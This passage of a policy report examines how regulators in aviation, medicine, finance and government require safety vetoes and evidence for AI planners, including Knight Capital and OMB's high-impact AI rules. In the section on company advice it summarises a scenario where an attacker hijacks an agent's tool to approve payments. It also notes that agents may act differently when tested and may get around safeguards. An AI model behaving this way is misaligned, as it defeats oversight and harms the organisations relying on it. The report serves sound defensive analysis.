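Checking each dose against a fixed maximum before delivery will catch 20 units that should have been 2, but not 4 units that should have been 2, because 4 is an ordinary dose after a meal. To catch that error, the veto would need data on what the patient has eaten and how much earlier insulin is still active, which would make it a second planner, as in the sepsis case. Software that forecasts low glucose and stops the pump early helps, but it relies on the same sensor as the planner. Stopping the pump is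 also safe only temporarily, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill after several hours without insulin. The backup for raising glucose quickly is sugar, but the patient has to be awake to eat it.

Evidence about the dosing software is therefore unavoidable, and the old evidence may no longer apply to each new version. The FDA addresses this with *predetermined change control plans*. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve these plans. The FDA issued its final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but once the FDA has authorised a plan for a device, the manufacturer must follow it.

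The plan goes to the FDA with the original application. It describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the method for developing and testing each one, and the benefits and risks. For the insulin pump, it might allow retraining on data from a new glucose sensor. It would state which patients' data the engineers may use, which data they must keep back for testing, and what the new version has to achieve, such as no increase in the time patients spend with glucose below 3.9 mmol/L. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If it fails, or if the manufacturer departs from the plan, the authorisation doesn't cover the change. The manufacturer can't use a plan to give the pump a different purpose.

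This gives a pump manufacturer some of the freedom to retrain that F3269 gives a drone company. The drone company relies on a monitor to limit the damage from a bad version, while the pump manufacturer relies on a test, agreed in advance, that should stop a bad version from being released. The pump's safety therefore depends on how well the test detects faults.

Testing an update may reveal little about rare harms. Suppose the plan allows one severe episode of low glucose per 1,000 patient-weeks. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher takes 3,000 patient-weeks without an episode, or 250 patients for twelve weeks. A company that releases an update every quarter would barely finish one trial before the next version was ready. It will probably prefer stored data and simulation, but stored data can't show how patients would have responded to doses the old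 version never gave. A sensible plan would keep changes small where the test is weak, release each version to a few patients first and set a threshold for returning to the old version.

### Public and private operators

Most of these rules apply to the machine or the site, regardless of who runs it. The draft UN regulation covers buses and lorries as well as cars, so a city's driverless bus would need the same kind of approval as a private coach. A public hospital and a private clinic can buy the same authorised insulin pump on the same evidence. ONR expects a safety case from a nuclear site whether a state body or a company holds the licence. In each case, a physical injury is equally serious whether the owner is public or private, and the operator can often rely on evidence the manufacturer has already gathered.

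Some public operators fall outside the usual safety rules. In the United States, a government agency that flies an aircraft for certain official purposes can itself be responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness. EU aviation rules generally exclude police, customs and firefighting flights unless a member state chooses to include them. OSHA's rule on hazardous chemicals doesn't cover state and local government employees unless their state runs its own workplace safety programme, although environmental rules on accidental releases may still apply. A city that inspects its bridges by drone may therefore have less outside scrutiny than a contractor doing the same job, and would have to arrange its own checks.

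The table compares the four sectors, with the usual case in each cell.

| | Aircraft | Industrial plant | Road vehicles | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | A recovery manoeuvre, then a hold or landing while fuel or battery lasts | Shutdown, held until someone resets it | A stop, but safety depends on the place and the traffic | Varies by patient; stopping treatment can itself do harm |
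| Time to act | Seconds | Seconds to hours, depending on the process | Seconds to brake; longer to reach a better place | Minutes to hours, but the error may not be visible |
| Independence required | Under F3269, assured monitor, switch and backup that use only checked data | Protection separate from ordinary control, as far as its integrity requires | The manufacturer justifies the design in its safety case | Depends on the device's risk analysis |
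| Test evidence | Coverage, timing and tests of the monitor; EASA also expects evidence about data and training | Failure-rate calculations, proof tests and independent assessment | Safety case, audits, tests and monitoring in service | Performance of the device itself, sometimes in a clinical trial |
| Approval of changes | Under F3269, little recertification for the planner; new evidence for the monitor | Analysis, authorisation and retesting for the protective system | UN: the authority may need to extend the approval. US: the manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | A new application for significant changes, unless an authorised change plan covers them |

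## Requirements in finance and commercial software operations

A US broker may not send a computer's orders to a stock exchange unless the broker's own controls can block them first, and European law has similar requirements. In most other commercial work, such as paying suppliers, answering customers or running cloud servers, a company can connect an AI planner to its live systems without outside approval.

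### The Market Access Rule

Brokers used to let some large customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. The orders bypassed the broker's systems, and some brokers ran no checks on them beforehand, an arrangement that traders called "naked" access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the orders add up to

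1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million.

The rule requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders before they reach the exchange if they look like mistakes or exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The limit applies to the total for each customer and for the broker, so checking each order separately is not enough. The same requirements apply whether a trader, a simple program or an AI planner produced the order.

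The broker must also keep "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, with narrow exceptions. If a hedge fund's planner keeps hitting the broker's limit, the fund can't raise the limit itself. The broker can use another company's checking software, but JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* reports that the broker must still investigate how well the software works. At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls are effective, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

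The rule lets the broker choose the size of the limits and sets no acceptable miss rate. A desk that normally trades $5 million a day could have a hard veto at $500 million, which would stop almost nothing. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, finds problems of this kind. Its *Market Access Rule* lists unreasonable limits, order types that firms had left out of their price checks, and firms that let an exchange set their limits.

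### Knight Capital

The rule had applied for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a botched software installation.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, it might send orders for 100 at a time, and a counter was supposed to stop it at 1,000. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter out of that code and didn't retest it. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth.

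The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server, where the old code kept sending orders to the market because it no longer counted the shares it had already traded. The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Knight checked orders earlier in the chain, but the fault arose after those checks, and Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving its router. Comparing those orders with the ones coming in would have exposed the fault.

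Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but it hadn't connected the limit to order entry, so the limit didn't block any orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, at an average of about $2.5 million a second. Even a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the router in under a minute if the limit had blocked orders automatically.

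Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant, according to NYU School of Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The SEC found Knight's annual certificate for 2012 defective because it didn't certify that the controls complied with the rule.

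### The European standard

The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Firms must count every order towards those limits as soon as they send it, so the running total does not lag behind the orders sent.

Firms also need a throttle that counts how many times a trading strategy has repeated. If a firm sets the throttle at 50, the system shuts down after the fiftieth repeat and stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on. A throttle on Knight's router could have stopped the old code before anyone worked out what was wrong.

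A firm can send an order that its controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade, after the risk management function verifies the decision and a designated person authorises it. The block is therefore a hard veto for the trader, or for an AI planner, though the firm can override it. The procedure does not cover soft warnings like those Citigroup's trader dismissed, because they do not block orders.

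RTS 6 also requires a *kill function*, which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders. It can't reverse completed trades. Knight was completing about 1,500 trades a second, so using a kill function after ten minutes would have left it holding the shares from roughly 900,000 trades. Their prices could still move against it, so cancelling orders is only part of reaching a safe state. The standard therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage their remaining positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

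Before deployment, firms have to test their algorithms away from live systems and set limits on how much a new one can trade. Each year the risk function validates the systems and their controls, and internal auditors check its report. Firms must also run stress tests at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Such a test might have shown that Knight's monitoring screen fell behind, but not whether a limit was low enough to catch a bad order. To check the limit, a firm has to send bad orders through a test system and count how many get past it.

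The testing rules don't cover an algorithm that chooses investments but leaves people to place the orders by hand. A firm could therefore let an untested AI planner recommend trades and rely on a trader to reject the bad ones. The experiments on human approval give little reason to assume that the trader would reject them.

### Bank model guidance

Banks have a longer tradition of checking the statistical model itself, which they call *model risk management*. Suppose a model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default within a year, and 5% do. Someone other than the model's developer compares the two figures, looks for the cause of the difference, and may have the bank correct the model or stop using it for that group.

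The three US federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes two main parts of validation, checking whether the model's design makes sense and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. Monitoring continues after approval. Validation normally comes before first use, and a bank that needs to use a model sooner should consider limiting the model's use.

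The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get changes made. Without the power to restrict a model, these experts can only report on it. But in their new guidance, the agencies judge validation by the quality of the review and don't require a separate department to do it. A bank also won't face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring the guidance.

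The guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin notifying national banks of the change, explains that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. When a veto checks payments proposed by a bank's AI agent, the guidance doesn't cover the agent. It covers the veto if that is a conventional statistical fraud model, but not if it applies such fixed rules.

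Banks must still meet general expectations for managing the risk of these tools, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, and the agencies can act against unsafe practices. In April the agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. Two months later, unnamed sources quoted in *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express) said regulators were questioning banks about AI but were not yet prescriptive.

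The OCC has been fairly encouraging. It wrote in a spring 2026 report that banks may consider expanding their use of agentic AI for "material financial decisions", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). It also warned in the report that methods for validating such systems are still evolving. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* quotes the OCC as supporting the use of AI in banks' core functions, provided that banks manage the risk safely. A bank that goes ahead now will have to decide for itself what counts as adequate evidence for the veto.

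### Advice for ordinary companies

Other US agencies are more cautious. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents written with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests considering whether to reduce or drop a low-value process instead of automating it. Dropping the process would be elimination, the top rank in the hierarchy of controls.

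The agencies describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's financial systems, email and contracts. The company checks these permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. In another scenario, a customer-support agent keeps using permissions that the system stored at start-up. The agencies recommend checking permissions again for every request.

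Much of their advice amounts to a hard veto. They recommend limits that agents can't override and say agents shouldn't be able to change their own permissions. If an agent asks to delete logs, the system should hold the request until a person approves it. High-impact actions should also need a person's approval. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are, because an agent could classify a £9,000 payment as routine.

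A hard spending limit can make part of the job of paying suppliers low-risk. If an agent can spend at most £1,000 a day and staff check the account every week, it can lose no more than about £7,000 between checks. The company needs evidence that the limit works on every payment route and that staff do the weekly check, but very little evidence about the agent's judgement.

The agencies also recommend regular tests of whether an agent can get around its safeguards, including human approval. They set no pass mark. They warn that current evaluation methods can miss critical problems and that agents may behave differently during a test. A company can avoid the second problem by having a tester send a forbidden command directly to the payment system, using the agent's credentials, and check that the system rejects it. The result then doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. Testers would still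 need to look for harm the agent could cause through permitted commands.

The agencies suggest requiring several AI agents to approve actions with moderate stakes, but this may add little protection if all the agents run on the same model.

### Certificates, contracts and insurance

This advice is voluntary. The EU AI Act imposes duties on some lenders and insurers, but most purchasing and cloud-administration agents need no official approval. Customers, auditors and insurers can still press for evidence.

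A customer might ask for certification to *ISO/IEC 42001*, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems, audit itself and correct problems. An outside body can certify that the organisation does these things. The standard calls for companies to verify and validate their AI systems but lets them choose the criteria. A company could therefore hold a certificate while its veto missed 10% of harmful payments, if it had accepted that rate in its own risk assessment.

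Customers of software companies often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the controls the company says it has. A "type 2" report covers how those controls operated over a period of months. The accountant might pick 25 changes to a live server and check that each has a recorded approval. If all 25 do, then by the rule of three, probably no more than about 12% of all changes lacked one. This check doesn't measure how many of the approved changes were harmful, because the records would be just as complete if the reviewer approved everything.

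US listed companies must also assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and the auditors of larger companies report on those controls separately. The assessment can cover controls on payments, but its purpose is to keep the accounts accurate. Accounts are still accurate if a company pays a fraudster and records the loss correctly.

Contracts can be more demanding. A buyer could require the supplier of an AI planner to give notice of every model update and to show that the updated model passes an agreed set of test cases before the update takes effect. Making the supplier pay for mistakes is harder, because business software contracts commonly cap liability, often at a year's fees. If a company pays £60,000 a year for a planner that sends £400,000 to a fraudster, a cap at that level leaves it at least £340,000 short.

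Insurance may not cover losses caused by AI systems. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps. The increase may be less alarming than it sounds, since few businesses used generative AI in 2021. Insurers that exclude these losses have no reason to test the veto, while those that cover them need its failure rate to set a price, and most companies probably can't supply that rate.

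The table compares what each source of requirements would make somebody test.

| | Status | Test of the veto | What can go untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule | Law for US brokers with market access | Yearly review of effectiveness, by a method the broker chooses | The share of bad orders that gets through |
| RTS 6 | Law for EU firms that trade by algorithm | Yearly stress test at twice peak volume | Whether the limits are low enough |
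| US bank model guidance | Not enforceable | Validation, if the veto is a statistical model | AI agents and fixed-rule vetoes |
| *Careful adoption* | Voluntary | Regular attempts to bypass safeguards | No pass mark, so any result could be acceptable |
| *ISO/IEC 42001* | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Whatever the company's own process specifies | The miss rate, if the company doesn't measure it |
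| SOC 2, type 2 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Samples of records showing that controls operated | Whether approved actions were harmful |

### What companies do in practice

Public evidence on how companies limit their agents is poor. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 65% of enterprises had experienced at least one incident involving an agent. The article doesn't give the survey's sample size or sponsor. The association's members include companies that sell security products, so readers should treat the figure with caution until they know who paid for the survey and how respondents were chosen.

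Even if the 65% figure were accurate, we could infer little from it about the risk from each agent. If a company runs 100 agents and each has an independent 1% chance of an incident in a year, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a company runs only two agents, each would need an independent chance of about 41% to reach 65%. The figure also doesn't show whether the companies had vetoes or whether the incidents got past them.

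FINRA's findings are better evidence of practice because they concern specific controls at firms it supervises. However, they cover only brokers, and they list failings without showing how common each one is. Anthropic's figure for Claude Code users who bypass its permission prompts is also more direct evidence than a survey of opinions, although it comes from a vendor and counts users rather than companies.

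### Whether companies can set their own standard

Companies often lose money when their AI planners fail, which is the best argument for letting them decide how much evidence they need. They also know their own operations, and a regulator would waste time by requiring thousands of tests for an agent that orders stationery.

Knight is a difficult case for this argument. Its loss was about 38 times the SEC's penalty and pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight had a strong financial reason to connect its limits to order entry but hadn't done so. One firm's failure doesn't prove that the incentive is useless, and other brokers may have improved their controls after Knight's loss. But the brokers who offered naked access were already legally responsible for every order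 sent under their identifiers, and some still ran no checks before orders went out, probably in part because customers valued the speed.

Knight's trading also affected other traders, who had no say in how Knight controlled its router. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some traders got better prices and others got worse ones.

A company also can't lose more than it has. Suppose a firm worth £10 million runs a planner with a 1 in 100 chance each year of doing £100 million of damage, nearly all of it to others. The expected damage is £1 million a year, but the owners' expected loss is only £100,000. A veto that removed the risk for £300,000 a year would benefit society overall but leave the owners worse off.

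In customer service, the company may even profit from an AI agent's errors. Suppose an agent handles 50,000 refund claims a year, averaging £40, and wrongly refuses 2% of them. Customers lose £40,000, which the company keeps. A daily spending limit wouldn't catch this, because refusing a refund costs the company nothing. Most customers also won't go to court over £40.

The argument works best where a mistake stays inside the company and quickly becomes visible, such as when an agent buys too much printer paper. It is weaker for cloud administration when the server holds other people's data, as PocketOS's did. For refunds, the company needs someone who isn't rewarded for keeping them low to check the agent's decisions. If the agent refuses 5,000 claims a year and 1,000 of those refusals are wrong, a random sample of 30 refusals would contain about six mistakes.

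## Requirements for government decisions and defence

A public body needs legal authority for each decision, and it generally has to give reasons, treat similar people alike and offer a way to appeal. Courts and legislatures expect this as well as a low error rate because someone whose disability benefit stops can't go elsewhere, as a shopper refused a fair refund can, and usually has no say in whether the agency uses an AI planner.

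### What an error rate leaves out

A decision can be accurate and still have no legal force. If a statute lets an official end a benefit once satisfied that the claimant has moved abroad, an official with that power has to reach that view. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian appeal court considered a computer-generated letter from the tax office that appeared to waive interest on a man's tax debt. The judges held by two to one that the letter wasn't a decision, because no official had concluded that the interest should be waived, so the taxpayer couldn't rely on it. Some statutes do treat a computer's output as an official's decision, so an agency has to check whether its own statute does. A safety veto can't give an agency legal authority it lacks, as Robodebt's unlawful debts showed.

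When a veto stops a benefit payment, the claimant needs a specific reason to dispute. A claimant who is told "Your employer reported wages of £1,900 in May" can send a payslip that proves otherwise, but "Our system found a risk score of 0.83" gives them nothing to answer. A veto system that can't produce specific reasons is therefore a poor fit for a benefits agency, even if it is rarely wrong.

An average can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose a planner handles 100,000 claims a year and gets 1% of them wrong. If people with two surnames make 5% of the claims, and the planner matches their records badly, they could suffer 500 of the 1,000 errors. Their error rate would be 10%, against about 0.5% for everyone else. Smaller gaps are harder to find. If a test on 3,000 random claims finds no errors, the overall error rate is probably below 0.1%, by the rule of three. But only about 150 of those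 claims would come from people with two surnames, and their error rate could still be as high as 2%, so the agency has to test that group separately.

Appeals correct only the errors that people challenge. If one in ten of the 1,000 people who received wrong decisions appealed and all of them won, 900 wrong decisions would stand. The agency would record 100 overturned decisions in 100,000, a tenth of the true error rate.

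### The US definition of high-impact AI

The main AI rules for US federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum mostly urges agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, jobs or government services.

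OMB lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as controlling the movement of robots that could seriously injure someone, deciding whether a person keeps a benefit, and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong for a particular system must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

The definition can cover a veto as well as a planner. OMB says AI creates risk when, for example, it "silently declines to take an action", which fairly describes a false veto on a benefit payment. But OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the memorandum doesn't cover a fixed-rule veto or a program like Robodebt's.

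Most of the argument has been about the words "principal basis". OMB says a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact. OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, that review supplies the justification for the decision (quoted in Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*).

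OPM's test is demanding if officials meet it. Suppose 5,000 people apply for a job, an AI model ranks them, and an official carefully and independently reviews the top 50 applications. Nobody has reviewed the other 4,950, so the ranking is surely a principal basis for rejecting them. OPM's test is also circular. To know whether reviewers think independently, an agency has to test them, for example with planted cases, but testing is one of the practices it can skip once it has decided that the use isn't high-impact.

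Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Alder that a tool can greatly affect an outcome without an agency counting it as high-impact, though he welcomed the memo's clear instructions. In the opinion article *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) calls it a fallacy for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to avoid the high-impact label by pointing to human review. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested the easier test of whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would also cover a spelling checker, so it would need a list of exceptions.

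Two offices at the Small Business Administration read the definition differently. Managers piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans said the use wasn't high-impact, although the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The agency's inspector general disagreed, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). OMB's list seems to support the inspector general, since it names both loans and fraud detection. The inspector general also found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses, so the agency's report of no such uses was little evidence that none existed.

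### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, OMB requires an agency to do the following:

1. Test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects expected results in the real world.
2. Complete an impact assessment and update it periodically.
3. Monitor performance and look for harm after deployment.
4. Train and assess the people who operate the AI.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, "when practicable", a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
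6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency that rents a model and can't inspect it may test it by querying it, or by giving the supplier test data and getting the results back. Querying gives better evidence because the agency sees the outputs itself. A supplier that receives the test data could also train on it, a risk OMB mentions in its advice on buying AI.

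The impact assessment covers the AI's purpose, its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs and the schedule for reassessment. Someone inside the agency who took no part in developing the system then reviews the assessment and notes any gaps. The reviewer sends comments to the person who will accept the risk and sign the assessment.

The reviewer can criticise the project but can't stop it, so this is a soft veto on deployment. The official who signs to accept the risk is also unlikely to be neutral. OMB wants officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept risk, and encourages agencies to choose people accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. These officials understand the work and will have to answer for failures, but they may also have promised results, such as clearing a backlog by spring. The reviewer may work for the same boss. In process plants,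 by contrast, IEC 61511 requires a senior assessor from outside the design project.

OMB sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't tell agencies to set their own. A single figure would make little sense for uses that range from reading breast scans to removing names from documents. Agencies must support the expected benefit with metrics or qualitative analysis and compare it with how they work now. If officials currently get 6% of claims wrong and the planner gets 4% wrong, the planner looks like an improvement, even if its errors are harder to explain or fall mostly on one group. An agency can make the signed acceptance of risk more specific by attaching limits to it, such as no more than 50 wrongly stopped payments a year and none stopped for longer than five days. Monitoring could then show whether the agency had exceeded those limits.

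The fail-safe requirement is the closest OMB comes to requiring a safety veto. It applies only when a fail-safe is practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices, so an agency could carry out all seven practices without a hard veto. OMB recognises that some safety mechanisms must act without waiting for a person's approval. But OMB doesn't specify how often a fail-safe may fail, or who the resulting state must be safe for. An agency that pays benefits, for example, would have to decide whether the fail-safe continues a payment or stops it.

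An appeal is useful only if the agency has kept the evidence. *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, from the National Archives, explains that AI material may count as a federal record if, for instance, the agency relies on it in a decision. Agencies may destroy some "intermediary" records once the next record exists. An agency that wants to explain a stopped payment should keep the planner's proposal, the data behind it and the veto's result at least until the appeal deadline has passed.

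The memorandum also gives the public no rights. If an agency skipped the testing, a claimant would have to challenge its decision in court on other legal grounds, such as the constitutional right to due process.

### Pilots, waivers and intelligence agencies

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. OMB doesn't say how large or long a pilot can be. A six-month trial in one regional office that decides 2,000 claims a week would affect 52,000 claims. Those claimants need the same protection as anyone else, so a pilot of a benefits planner should start with shadow operation.

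The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, but must find in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew the waiver every year. These conditions are stricter than those for a pilot, but the officer who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

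Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices, though OMB encourages them to. The memorandum doesn't cover AI that forms part of a national security system. The Defense Department has to apply the practices to its other high-impact uses, but it doesn't have to list those uses publicly.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. According to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had also retired four other uses or moved them back to an earlier stage.

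Those 810 completed fields are the best result in FedScoop's check, but they are the agency's own account of its procedures. Patients can learn from them that someone tested a colonoscopy tool, but the agency doesn't have to report how many growths the tool missed.

Other agencies complied less fully or reclassified their uses. The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, two versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact. That could well be right for a general office assistant, since few people's rights depend on it. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review wasn't complete. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining uses. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland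 Security had published no update and didn't reply to FedScoop.

Waivers were rare. The US Department of Energy had one, which waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department didn't need the waiver, because it had classed the tool as not high-impact.

Reclassification has been much more common. FedScoop found that agencies across the government reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, of which 12%, or roughly 430, were high-impact. Another 110 were in categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but the agencies decided they weren't. Agencies therefore used written determinations to exempt about a fifth of the uses that might have needed the practices. Some of these determinations are surely correct, but nobody outside the agencies can tell how many because the published reasons are often short or missing.

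DHS posted its update in July, three months late. By then it had more than 50 high-impact uses, some not yet deployed. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several odd changes. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously reported. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate reader that had been operating since September 2025 back to "pilot", a status that can exempt it from the practices. ICE also removed the reader's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress".

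The Transportation Security Administration raised one screening tool's classification to high-impact. It described the tool's safeguards but wrote that an appeal process was not applicable. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending.

An AI inventory can include all the required information and still contain almost no evidence that the systems are safe. In February the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the required information in DHS's January inventory. But the entries give little detail about how well the immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

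A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its internal AI requirements, including its list of prohibited uses, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. The prohibited uses include improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that a waiver requires no independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or expiry date.

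A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so DHS should still have to meet OMB's conditions to skip one of OMB's minimum practices. The new power matters most where DHS's own rules go further than OMB's, because one official can now override what used to be a hard veto.

The government is preparing to use AI for more of the public's dealings with agencies. An order of 29 September 2026 creates America.gov, where people will be able to ask questions in plain language and, if agencies allow it, complete transactions. A second order tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. For now the new term covers the same systems, according to Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), so it shouldn't change which systems OMB's rules cover.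 If people can apply for benefits through America.gov, that part of the site would probably fall within one of OMB's presumed high-impact categories.

### Whether agencies can keep a person in the loop

Two officials disagreed about human oversight of AI at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and contractors (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a well-protected network. Ajay Phogat, a technology adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop" (MeriTalk, 2026).

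Rojas is right that staff can't carefully review every action of a fast planner. His restrictions on privileges are also sound, because they work whether or not anyone is watching. Another speaker, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal, recommended placing controls outside the model and giving the responsible employee a kill switch. But monitoring and a kill switch work only if someone notices the problem in time.

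The two men were talking mainly about cyber security, and their positions are easier to reconcile if we separate kinds of action. If an agent restarts a server, software can check the command and a person can review a sample of such commands later. If an agency ends someone's food assistance, a shortage of staff doesn't remove the claimant's right to reasons or an appeal. An agency that can't afford enough people to decide every claim can still use a planner to gather documents or approve straightforward claims, and leave refusals to its staff. Claimants will wait longer, which also harms them, so the agency should measure delays as well as errors.

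### Canada's graded directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, is clearer about when a person must decide. It applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, so an agency can't avoid it by having an official sign at the end. This is close to the test Friedler proposed. The directive also isn't limited to modern AI, so it would cover a rule-based system like Robodebt.

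Before using a system, the agency answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score puts the system at one of four levels, and the main requirements get stricter at higher levels.

| Level | Likely effect | Peer review | Who can decide | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | None | The system alone | None |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | At least one source | The system alone | None |
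| III | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | At least one source | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high; irreversible | At least two sources | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Peer reviewers can come from government, universities, research groups or contractors. They can therefore be more independent of the agency than OMB's reviewer, though an agency can still choose an expert from another federal department. The agency publishes its assessment, tests its data for unintended bias, and tells people how to challenge a decision. At Levels III and IV, it also needs a backup plan in case the system is unavailable.

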